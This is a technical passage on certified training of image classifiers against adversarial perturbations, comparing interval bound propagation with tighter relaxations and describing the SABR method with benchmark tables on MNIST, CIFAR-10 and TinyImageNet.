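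CTBENCH gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons. For each image, Mao and colleagues drew 50 random perturbations from a normal distribution, cut off at ±1 and multiplied by ε. They ran all 50 through the network and counted the neurons that were on for some and off for others. Every neuron counted this way is unstable, so the count cannot exceed the true number. They use it as a measure of loss fragmentation. Each combination of on and off neurons gives one linear piece of the network, and more switching neurons mean more pieces. Gradients from one piece are a poor guide to the next, so fragmentation makes attacks less reliable and also increases the computation that proofs require.

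On MNIST, adversarial training and certified training both left far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training did. Certified training left the fewest when the test radius matched the training radius. At ε = 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a recent adversarial method. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. With fewer unstable neurons, the network has fewer linear pieces around each input, so the worst input is easier to find. This may be why a weak one-step attack often works as well as a strong one inside certified training. A larger training radius did not reliably reduce the number of unstable neurons further.

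The sampling works well for IBP networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it found 0.97% of neurons unstable, and interval bounds showed that the true share was at most 1.26%. Interval bounds are too loose to provide a similar check for adversarially trained networks, where sampling may miss many unstable neurons. Random changes to many pixels largely cancel, whereas the worst-case change moves every pixel in the direction that most affects the neuron. For a neuron that reads all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with weights of equal size, the best of 50 random samples moves the neuron's input by only about 3% of the largest possible amount. The true share of unstable neurons in a PGD network thus lies between a low sampled figure and a high interval figure, and the advantage of certified training could be larger than CTBENCH measured.

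CTBENCH also measured model utilisation, the share of neurons that are on at the clean input. Ordinary training gave 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. Better certified methods did not always keep more neurons on than IBP, although researchers had expected them to because they took the low share in IBP networks as a sign of wasted capacity. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, two newer methods that combine interval bounds with attacks switched off more neurons than IBP but had higher natural and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons on than IBP and again performed better. On CIFAR-10 at the large radius, no certified method kept its neurons on, while the adversarial methods behaved much as they did on MNIST.

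Mao and colleagues suggest that a good method keeps as many neurons on as the task needs. The measure cannot test that idea directly, because it counts every active neuron as used, whether or not it contributes to the classification. Once training has switched a neuron off for all inputs, it is hard to recover, because a ReLU that is off passes back no gradient. The early epochs, when the radius is still growing from zero, may therefore determine much of a network's final capacity.

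## Why tighter bounds have trained worse networks than interval bounds

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues showed that training with interval bound propagation (IBP) beat existing methods with tighter sound bounds in most settings, even though interval bounds reduce accuracy by overestimating the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP certified 32.04% of test images, while an earlier method with tighter bounds certified 21.78%. The earlier method was ahead only at ε = 2/255.

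### Replacing a ReLU with two straight lines

The tighter bounds come from linear relaxations. Take an unstable neuron whose input z runs from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Its output always lies between two straight lines:

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower slope s can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN, which some papers call DeepPoly, minimizes the area between the lines by setting s to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. CAP (the convex adversarial polytope, equivalent to DeepZ) gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

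To bound a score gap, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces each hidden neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. Repeating this layer by layer turns the gap into a linear function of the input, whose maximum over the perturbation region is easy to compute. For the small two-neuron network, this gives the gap bound of +0.5 from the previous section. The loss at that bound is 0.974, compared with 1.701 for IBP and 0.474 for the true worst case.

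Neither CROWN nor CAP is tighter than IBP on every network. In the small network, CAP's lower line for each hidden neuron is z/2, which allows an output of −1, whereas IBP keeps the output at 0 or above. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3. IBP bounds certified 89.32% of the test images, CROWN 34.74% and CAP 2.23%, because the network had adapted to the bound used in training. Relaxations are therefore called tight or loose based on their performance on networks trained without certified methods.

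### CROWN-IBP

The lines for each neuron depend on l and u, so CROWN needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It computes them by running the same backward pass once for each neuron. In a network with L layers of n neurons, this takes about Ln times as long as an ordinary forward pass. Gowal and colleagues measured training times on a small MNIST network: 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and about two minutes for CAP, even with an approximation that speeds it up.

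Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation with CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP to get l and u for the hidden neurons and runs the backward pass only for the final score gaps. The extra computation then grows with the number of classes instead of the number of neurons. On the small network, CROWN-IBP also gives +0.5, because IBP is exact for the first layer.

CROWN-IBP training uses a weighted average of the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds on each gap, which is still sound because both are upper bounds. In most experiments, the weight on the tighter bound falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows, so the last phase is pure IBP training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this schedule reached a best certified accuracy of 33.06%, against 29.19% for the paper's own IBP runs. At 2/255, keeping the tighter bound throughout gave 53.97%, against 44.81% for IBP. The tighter bound therefore helped throughout training at the small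 radius, but only at the start at the large radius.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations. They measured each relaxation's tightness by using it to certify the same ordinarily trained MNIST network at many radii, then taking the area under the certified accuracy curve. They then trained networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One of the five, hBox, keeps exact linear expressions through linear layers and stable neurons but uses plain intervals for unstable neurons. The version of CROWN-IBP they used never switches to IBP.

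| Training bound | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST certified (%) | CIFAR-10 certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| CAP | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest bound, trained the best networks in five of the six dataset and network combinations tested. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

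The comparison with hBox shows that the problem is in the optimisation. On any given network, hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies, and sometimes more, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Gradient descent did worse with hBox, by 3.1 points on this MNIST network and by 17 points on a fully connected one. Jovanović and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the loss, shown in the middle columns of the table.

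### Jumps and ratios in the loss

The first property is discontinuity. Consider a neuron ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. The input to the ReLU has bounds l = w − 1 and u = w + 1. If w is slightly negative, |l| is larger than u, so CROWN uses the lower line 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0. If w is slightly positive, CROWN switches to the line x + w, whose lowest value is w − 1. Increasing w from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore drops the bound from 0 to −0.99, although the neuron's true minimum is 0 in both cases. The gradient at w = −0.01 is zero, so it does not reflect the drop.

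The jumps in hBox occur when a neuron becomes stable. For example, the difference between two identical neurons ReLU(x + w) is always 0. For w just below 1, both neurons are unstable, and hBox gives a lower bound of almost −2 on the difference. At w = 1 they become stable, their exact expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP and CAP have no jumps because their bounds change continuously as a neuron passes from unstable to stable.

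The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose a neuron's input is wx + ½, with x between −1 and 1 and w greater than ½. IBP's upper bound on the output is w + ½, which is linear in w. In CROWN and CAP, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input, so here the slope is (w + ½)/(2w). Later layers add up many such ratios with different denominators and then divide again. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights along a line and worked out the degree of the resulting polynomials. The degree stays at 1 for IBP and hBox, but for CROWN and CAP with two hidden layers of M neurons it can reach 6M², or 60,000 for M = 100. The real curve may be much simpler than this worst case, but functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent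 gets stuck.

The table alone is weak evidence for this account. CROWN-IBP has both faults, yet it beat hBox and CAP, which have one each, on CIFAR-10. In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues trained with IBP but widened every interval before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that jumped between zero and that fixed amount as the bounds moved. The jumping version was always tighter. On MNIST with a fixed amount of 1, the fixed version certified 80.0%, while the jumping version certified 81.8% with few jumps, 79.0% with many and 57.0% with the most. Enough jumps can therefore outweigh a gain in tightness, though a few do little harm.

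They also tried to repair the relaxations. Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the switch between lines but makes the bound looser and creates a new jump where a neuron turns off. Extending that line to neurons that are always off removes the new jump but makes the bound much looser. Both versions produced worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modifications they tested beat IBP.

### Smoothness and the growing radius

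In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues tracked the training loss on CIFAR-10 as they raised ε from 0 to 8/255. Early in the schedule the loss was 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for CAP, as expected from the tightness of their bounds. By the end IBP had a lower loss than both. They also measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step and how far the gradient turned from one step to the next. The loss stayed smooth for IBP throughout, but was rough for CAP early in the schedule and for CROWN-IBP in the middle.

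Their theory explains why the IBP loss is smooth. Every relaxation bounds the gap by a linear function of the input with some slope vector g. They proved an upper limit on how much the training gradient can change in one step, and two of its three terms depend on how g varies with the weights. IBP bounds each neuron by constants, so its g is zero and both terms vanish. An upper limit does not prove that the other losses are rough, so the evidence for that comes from the measurements.

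They then built a tight bound with a smoother loss. It works like CROWN-IBP, except that it tightens the bound for each example by choosing the lower slopes with a single gradient step. Most of these slopes end up at 0. The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a shallow network, with each method certified by its own bound.

| ε | IBP (%) | CROWN-IBP (%) | CAP (%) | Lee and colleagues' bound (%) |
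|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
| 6/255 | 31.21 | 28.96 | 30.97 | 33.10 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

Tight bounds do better at a radius of 2/255, but IBP overtakes both CROWN-IBP and CAP by 6/255, so the paradox is mostly about large radii. Lee and colleagues argue that tight bounds fit the network well to a small radius early in the schedule, and that the rough loss then keeps it from reaching weights that suit a larger radius. This would also explain why CROWN-IBP needs to switch to IBP at 8/255. In their runs on a deeper network, CROWN-IBP certified 26.66% without the switch, while Zhang and colleagues had published 33.06% with it. At 2/255 the switch lowered certified accuracy from 53.78% to 47.74%.

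Zhang and colleagues had offered another explanation, that linear relaxations over-regularise. When they trained a small MNIST network with CAP, the second layer's weights grew until ε passed about 0.2, then began to shrink, and the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing. The two accounts are compatible, because an optimiser that cannot find better weights may lower the loss by shrinking the ones it has.

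### Smoothing the loss with noise

If rough losses cause the paradox, smoothing them should make tight bounds useful. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. For ReLU(x + w), this turns the sudden drop at w = 0 into a gradual slope that the optimiser can detect from nearby. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable even if the original one jumps. Too little noise leaves the drops almost as sudden, and too much flattens the loss until no minimum remains.

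This average cannot be computed exactly, so two methods were used to estimate its gradient. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at 256 perturbed copies of the weights and infers the gradient from the differences. It doesn't need the gradient of the bound, but some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The second, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies. It is up to 40 times faster but can miss jumps in the bound. In the ReLU(x + w) example, the gradient of the bound is 0 on one side of the drop and 1 on the other, so averaging these gradients doesn't capture the drop.

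The table gives the certified accuracy for CROWN with and without RGS. Balauca and colleagues used the same complete verifier on every network, so the differences do not come from how well each bound certifies the networks trained with it.

| Network and task | IBP (%) | CROWN (%) | CROWN with RGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.88 |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 41.14 |
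| CNN5, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 |
| CNN5, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 87.71 | not reported | 87.04 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 29.12 | not reported | 25.25 |

Smoothing reversed the ranking on CNN3, which has only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. On the larger CNN5, CROWN beat IBP at the small radii even without smoothing, by almost eight points on CIFAR-10, and smoothing added less than two points. At the large radii, smoothed CROWN did worse than IBP. Starting from an IBP-trained network helped, but it raised the CIFAR-10 result to only 29.25%, 0.13 points above the starting network.

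At small radii, the smoothed networks also beat the strongest interval-based competitor of the same size, which was trained with a mix of adversarial and interval losses. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, using a CNN5 with 1.25 million weights, the smoothed network reached 59.34% certified accuracy and the competitor 56.36%. RGS only doubles the computation CROWN needs, but CROWN itself is too slow for CNN7, on which interval-based methods certify more than 60% at this radius.

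The results support the roughness explanation at small radii, but something else must limit tight bounds at large radii. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large ε makes so many neurons unstable that verification becomes too hard without IBP's strong regularisation. If so, IBP is useful at large radii partly because its bounds are loose.

### What interval training needs to converge

IBP has a smooth loss, but its bounds are so wide at the start of training that it needs Gowal and colleagues' gradual schedule for ε and the weight on the clean loss. Training can stall even with that schedule. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) used it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255. The clean error quickly fell to about 20%, but IBP certified no test images for more than 100 epochs. On MNIST, training did not converge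 when ε grew 2.5 times faster. Adding a penalty on the width of the interval bounds at every layer fixed both problems, with final accuracies similar to those of ordinary IBP.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the wide boxes to the initial weights. On average, a layer whose neurons each read n inputs multiplies the width of the box by

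(n/2) · E|W|

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. Xavier initialisation, a common default, gives a factor of √n/4, which is 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. This narrows the boxes but leaves propagation tightness unchanged.

They also added batch normalisation after every layer and two penalties that apply only while ε is growing. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's input and centres it near zero, which keeps IBP from switching off too many neurons. The penalties discourage boxes much wider than the input box and an imbalance between always-on and always-off neurons. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with 160 epochs, certified accuracy was 30.57% with none of these changes, 32.99% with full batch normalisation and 34.42% with all the changes. The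 new initialisation did not help on its own (32.37%), but removing it from the full recipe lowered the result to 33.66%.

With the same network and schedule, CROWN-IBP certified only 30.33%, less than plain IBP with batch normalisation. Earlier CROWN-IBP training had needed 2,000 epochs to reach 33.38%. Much of the benefit of CROWN-IBP at this radius may therefore have come from correcting IBP's poor start, which better initial conditions also do in about a twentieth of the training time.

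Once training has converged, the IBP bound is often nearly exact. For Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of test images, and an exact solver with a time limit raised this to 32.04%. The difference was larger at 2/255 (44.12% versus 50.02%), which again suggests that interval bounds are loosest at small radii.

### Networks with precise interval bounds exist

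A network can adapt to IBP in this way because many networks compute the same function, and some have much tighter interval bounds than others. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute the function that equals 1 for x below 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For x between 0 and 2, IBP bounds the first between −1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which is the function's true range.

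Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and for any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box of inputs in the region are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on the box. So for any accurate and robust classifier, there is a network that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify about as often as a complete verifier could certify the original.

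The proof builds the network explicitly. It cuts the range of the function into thin horizontal slices and approximates each slice with a sum of bumps. Each bump equals 1 on a block of grid points and falls to 0 before the neighbouring points. Clipping each sum at 1 keeps the interval error of a slice below the slice's height, and only about four slices contribute error for a given box.

This network is far too large to use. A grid with two points for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² points, and the construction may need a separate bump for each of a vast number of blocks. Baader and colleagues give no training method and leave open how large such a network must be and how hard it is to find. Training follows a gradient from random weights in a network of fixed size, and the theorem does not imply that this leads to a precise network. The theorem therefore shows that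 interval bounds are not too crude in principle, but it does not explain how much accuracy a network of practical size must lose.

Earlier work showed that some convex piecewise linear functions of one variable have no ReLU network with exact IBP bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that tighter relaxations allow exact bounds for more functions of one variable, and can allow exponentially more networks to represent the same function with exact bounds. It also proved that some convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of several variables have no ReLU network with exact bounds, even under the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

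## Training on a small box around an adversarial example

Interval bounds give a loss that gradient descent can lower reliably, but their excess width reduces accuracy. Tighter relaxations remove some of that excess but make the loss harder to optimise. Müller and colleagues kept interval bounds but applied them to a smaller region. Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), attacks each training example, places a small box around the input that the attack finds, and trains on the interval bound for that box alone.

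### The algorithm

The region ratio λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the radius of the small box as a fraction of ε. Each training step on an input x proceeds as follows.

1. Run PGD over the whole perturbation region and keep the resulting input x′ₐ.
2. Set the radius of the small box to λε.
3. Move x′ₐ inward until the small box fits inside the perturbation region. Any coordinate that lies further than (1 − λ)ε from its clean value moves back to exactly that distance. The result, x*, is the centre of the box.
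4. Propagate the box from x* − λε to x* + λε through the network with interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives an upper bound ūᵢ on the score gap of each wrong class.
5. Update the weights to lower ln(1 + Σ exp(ūᵢ)), plus a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

Step 5 uses the same formula as ordinary IBP training, and only the box differs. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the code first clips the perturbation region to that range and then scales each pixel's remaining range by λ. A black pixel can only become brighter, so its radius is λε/2.

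Müller and colleagues used eight PGD steps, with a step size of ε/2 for the first four, a tenth of that for the next three and a hundredth of it for the last. Mao and colleagues report in CTBENCH that, compared with an ordinary training step, an IBP step takes about twice as long and a SABR step with M attack steps takes about M + 2 times as long. With eight attack steps, a SABR step therefore takes about five times as long as an IBP step, and the attack accounts for most of the computation.

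At λ = 0, the box is a single point. Step 3 leaves the input found by the attack unchanged, IBP computes the network's scores there, and the loss is the adversarial loss. At λ = 1, step 3 moves every coordinate back to its clean value, the box fills the whole perturbation region, and the loss is the IBP loss regardless of what the attack found.

De Palma and colleagues proved that the loss rises continuously, or at least never falls, as λ goes from 0 to 1. The reason is that the boxes are nested. In each coordinate, the small interval widens equally on both sides until one end reaches the edge of the region. That end then stays fixed while the other keeps moving outward. Each box therefore contains all the smaller ones, and IBP never gives a lower upper bound for a larger box. It follows that

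adversarial loss ≤ SABR loss ≤ IBP loss

The true worst-case loss lies between the same two limits, but it can be on either side of the SABR loss.

### A small box on the small network

In the two-neuron example, the perturbation region is the square in which x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The true worst gap is −0.5, and the IBP bound is +1.5. The successful attack ended at (1, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, the box has radius 0.1. To keep the box inside the square, its centre must be at least 0.1 from the edge, so it moves to (0.9, 0.1).

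Inside this box, x₁ runs from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.2. The input to h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the input to h₂ between 0.6 and 1, so both neurons stay on. The upper bound on the gap is 1.2 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.3. This gives a loss of 0.554, which is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.474 than the 1.701 from IBP on the full region.

For a general λ, the upper limits of the two neurons add up to 2 + 2λ, and the bound is

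2λ − 0.5

The overestimate is 2λ, so it grows in proportion to the size of the box. The bound is 0 at λ = 0.25 and positive for larger boxes, even though no input in the box causes an error.

Most of the improvement comes from the gap interval's smaller radius, which is 0.4 for the box with λ = 0.1 and 2 for the full region. The centre changes less, from −0.5 for the full region to −0.7 for the box. SABR's loss therefore depends mostly on the centre, which is the gap the network computes at x*, and less on the radius, whose contribution penalises loose bounds. This makes the loss behave more like that of adversarial training.

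### A bound for the box, not for the region

The other PGD run started at (−0.5, −0.2), where both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so it never moved. With λ = 0.1, the box around that point has x₁ between −0.6 and −0.4 and x₂ between −0.3 and −0.1. The inputs to the neurons are at most −0.5 and −0.1, so both stay off and the upper bound on the gap is −2.5. The full perturbation region contains inputs with a gap of −0.5, so −2.5 is too low by 2 to be an upper bound for that region.

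| λ | Bound after the successful attack | Loss | Bound after the failed attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.474 | −2.5 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.554 | −2.5 | 0.079 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 | −2.3 | 0.096 |
| 1 | +1.5 | 1.701 | +1.5 | 1.701 |

After the failed attack, the bound stays below the true worst gap until λ reaches 2/3. If the formula for the gap had 1.5 instead of 2.5, the perturbation region would contain a misclassified input with a gap of +0.5, but SABR with λ = 0.1 would compute a bound of −1.5 and a loss well below ln 2. The SABR loss bounds the loss inside the small box but not over the whole perturbation region, so a low value does not certify the example.

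Covering the whole region with small boxes would restore soundness. Earlier methods did this for adversarial patches, where an attacker alters one small area of an image, and for geometric changes such as rotation, because these need few boxes. When every pixel can change independently, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. With λ = 0.1, each value needs ten intervals, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values needs 10³⁰⁷² boxes.

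Müller and colleagues measured the error of the SABR, IBP and PGD estimates of the worst gap on MNIST at ε = 0.1. They used networks with only three layers so that an exact solver could find the true value. They trained one network with IBP and one with SABR at λ = 0.1, and compared the estimates on the first 100 test images. The SABR estimate often fell below the true value, but on average it was closer than the IBP bound or the PGD attack. This PGD attack was much stronger than the one inside SABR, with 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class, so on these small networks the box did more than compensate for SABR's weaker attack. The experiment does not show whether the same holds for larger networks, where the exact solver is too slow to check.

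### Where the box has to be

Müller and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 with λ = 0.05 and testing on the first 1,000 test images.

| Version | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SABR | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Box centred on the clean image | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Box at a random place in the region | 84.1 | 28.3 |
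| Box placed by a one-step attack | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Box allowed to stick out of the region | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| CROWN-IBP bounds inside the box | 80.3 | 56.7 |

Certified accuracy falls by more than half when the small box is centred on the clean image or placed at random, rather than placed by an attack. In a box centred on the clean image, no pixel changes by more than a twentieth of ε. A randomly placed box contains larger changes, but random changes to many pixels largely cancel in their effect on the network's scores. Both versions are more accurate on clean images, as expected from weaker regularisation.

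Using an attack at all matters much more than how good the attack is. A one-step attack lowers certified accuracy by 2.8 points. Leaving out step 3, so that the box can extend beyond the perturbation region, raises it by 0.9 points, but that is only nine images, too few to show a real advantage. The last row shows the paradox of certified training on a smaller scale. CROWN-IBP is generally tighter than IBP, yet the network trained with it has 4.3 points less certified accuracy, even though the bounds on a small box are less loose to begin with.

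### Shrinking the output of unstable ReLUs

For their main CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues weakened the regularisation further by narrowing the intervals inside the network. When a ReLU's input interval runs from a negative l to a positive u, they shrank its output interval from [0, u] to [0, 0.8u]. Neurons that are on or off throughout the small box keep their ordinary intervals.

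An unstable neuron with inputs from −1 to 3 then gets the output interval 0 to 2.4, although an input of 3 produces an output of 3. Shrinking removes the last guarantee, because the resulting bound may be too low even for inputs inside the small box. In the small network, the successful attack with λ = 0.5 gives a box in which both neurons are unstable, with upper limits of 1.6 and 1.4. Shrinking lowers these limits to 1.28 and 1.12, which lowers the bound on the gap from +0.5 to −0.1. The true worst gap is −0.5, so the shrunken bound is still an overestimate here, though a smaller one.

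Shrinking also makes the loss discontinuous. When l rises through 0, the neuron becomes stable and its upper limit jumps from 0.8u to u. Such jumps damaged training with some of the tighter relaxations, but the network at this radius still had the best results of its time. Müller and colleagues used shrinking only for this network, and Mao and colleagues used the factor of 0.8 in CTBENCH only at this radius. With shrinking, λ = 1 no longer gives ordinary IBP training.

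### Proving robustness after training

The SABR loss doesn't guarantee robustness over the whole region, so a verifier has to prove it after training. IBP is too loose for this because SABR doesn't train the network to have narrow intervals over the full region. Mao and colleagues compared three verifiers on their CTBENCH networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The strongest was MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses more flexible shapes than boxes to capture dependencies between neurons.

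| Training | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by CROWN-IBP (%) | Certified by MN-BaB (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |

The choice of verifier hardly affects the IBP network, but it reverses the ranking of the IBP and SABR networks. IBP certifies the SABR network on only an eighth of the test images, while MN-BaB certifies it on more than five times as many. Because MN-BaB can split unstable neurons into cases, the SABR network does not need the narrow full-region intervals that reduce the IBP network's accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* credits the use of branch and bound after training for the better trade-offs of methods like SABR, which combine attacks with bounds.

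Mao and colleagues trained their SABR network in under seven hours, but certifying it on the 10,000 test images took about 44 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Even then, about 2% of the images withstood the attacks but were not proved robust.

### Results in 2022

Müller and colleagues compared SABR with the best published results on three datasets. The largest, TinyImageNet, contains small photographs from 200 classes. The IBP figures come from Shi and colleagues' improved training recipe, with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

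| Dataset and ε | λ | IBP natural (%) | IBP certified (%) | SABR natural (%) | SABR certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 98.84 | 97.95 | 99.23 | 98.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 97.67 | 93.10 | 98.75 | 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 66.84 | 52.85 | 79.24 | 62.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 48.94 | 34.97 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 25.92 | 17.87 | 28.85 | 20.46 |

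On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, natural accuracy rose by 12.4 points and certified accuracy by 10.0. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by 3.4 points but certified accuracy by only 0.16. The values of λ also varied with the radius, giving much larger boxes at the larger radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Part of these gains could come from the verifier, since earlier researchers had certified their IBP networks with IBP alone, while Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB. To check, Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on the published networks they could obtain. At 8/255, it certified 35.30% of images for the IBP network and 35.25% for a SABR network, so SABR's small advantage in certified accuracy disappeared. SABR still had higher natural accuracy, at 52.00% against 48.94%.

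At 2/255, no IBP network was available, but MN-BaB raised a CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy from the published 53.97% to 58.19%. Attacks reduced the CROWN-IBP network's adversarial accuracy to 59.58%, below the 62.57% that MN-BaB certified for SABR, so no verifier could have closed that gap. For IBP, the CTBENCH table suggests that the verifier accounts for about two of the ten points.

At 2/255, IBP-R, the adversarial method with an interval penalty, was only about a point behind SABR in both natural and certified accuracy, but at 8/255 its certified accuracy was more than seven points lower. SABR was competitive at both radii because a single parameter adjusts how much of the region the intervals cover. However, SortNet, an architecture that limits how much its scores can change with the input, did much better than SABR at 8/255, with 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy.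 At 2/255, SortNet was more than ten points behind SABR in natural accuracy and almost six in certified accuracy.

Small differences in these tables mean little. De Palma and colleagues point out that researchers in this area, including Müller and colleagues, commonly tuned their settings on the same test images they used for the final results. Some of the gaps are also smaller than random variation. When Mao and colleagues later repeated SABR training at 8/255 with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the certified accuracy was 0.62 points, about four times the original gain over IBP. The gains at 2/255 are far too large to be explained by tuning on test images or by random variation, and Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR generally remained the strongest method at high natural accuracy after they retuned all its competitors.

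### Gradients and neuron states

The gradient comparison in the section on approximation error shows how much the conflict between robustness and accuracy eases with smaller boxes. For a network trained with SABR at λ = 0.05, the SABR gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the clean gradient, compared with 0.56 for IBP. A small step following the SABR gradient therefore lowers the clean loss at 81% of the fastest possible rate, compared with 56% for the IBP gradient. This makes the SABR loss a better guide to clean accuracy, as its smaller radius term would suggest. However, the two gradients come from networks with different weights, so measuring both losses on the same network would be necessary to isolate the effect of the loss.

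SABR kept nearly as many neurons in use as adversarial training with PGD did, and left far fewer for a verifier to split. In the SABR network, 35.9% of ReLUs were on at the clean input, close to the share for PGD and well above the share for IBP. Interval bounds over the whole perturbation region left 3.67% of its ReLUs possibly unstable, about three times the share for IBP but about an eighteenth of the share for PGD.

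Loose interval bounds may exaggerate the contrast with PGD, but they leave less doubt about SABR. In their own SABR network at the same radius, Mao and colleagues found that 1.37% of neurons switched under random perturbations, and interval bounds showed that no more than 2.82% could switch. Even 2.82% is less than three times the share in their IBP network, which helps to explain why MN-BaB could finish most of its proofs.

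## How box size sets the strength of regularisation

SABR trains on the interval bound for a small box, and the bound depends on how wide the box is once propagated to the score gaps. A smaller starting box therefore weakens the regularisation. The amount of weakening depends on the layers in between, because linear layers and ReLUs change the box's width differently.

### Linear layers

If a box has the same radius δ in every coordinate, a linear layer gives each output neuron a radius of δ times its row sum, which is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Halving δ therefore halves the output radius. In the small two-neuron network, both hidden neurons and the score gap have a row sum of 2.

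The table shows the average row sum in each layer of three seven-layer networks that Müller and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Linear 1 | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
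| Linear 2 | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |

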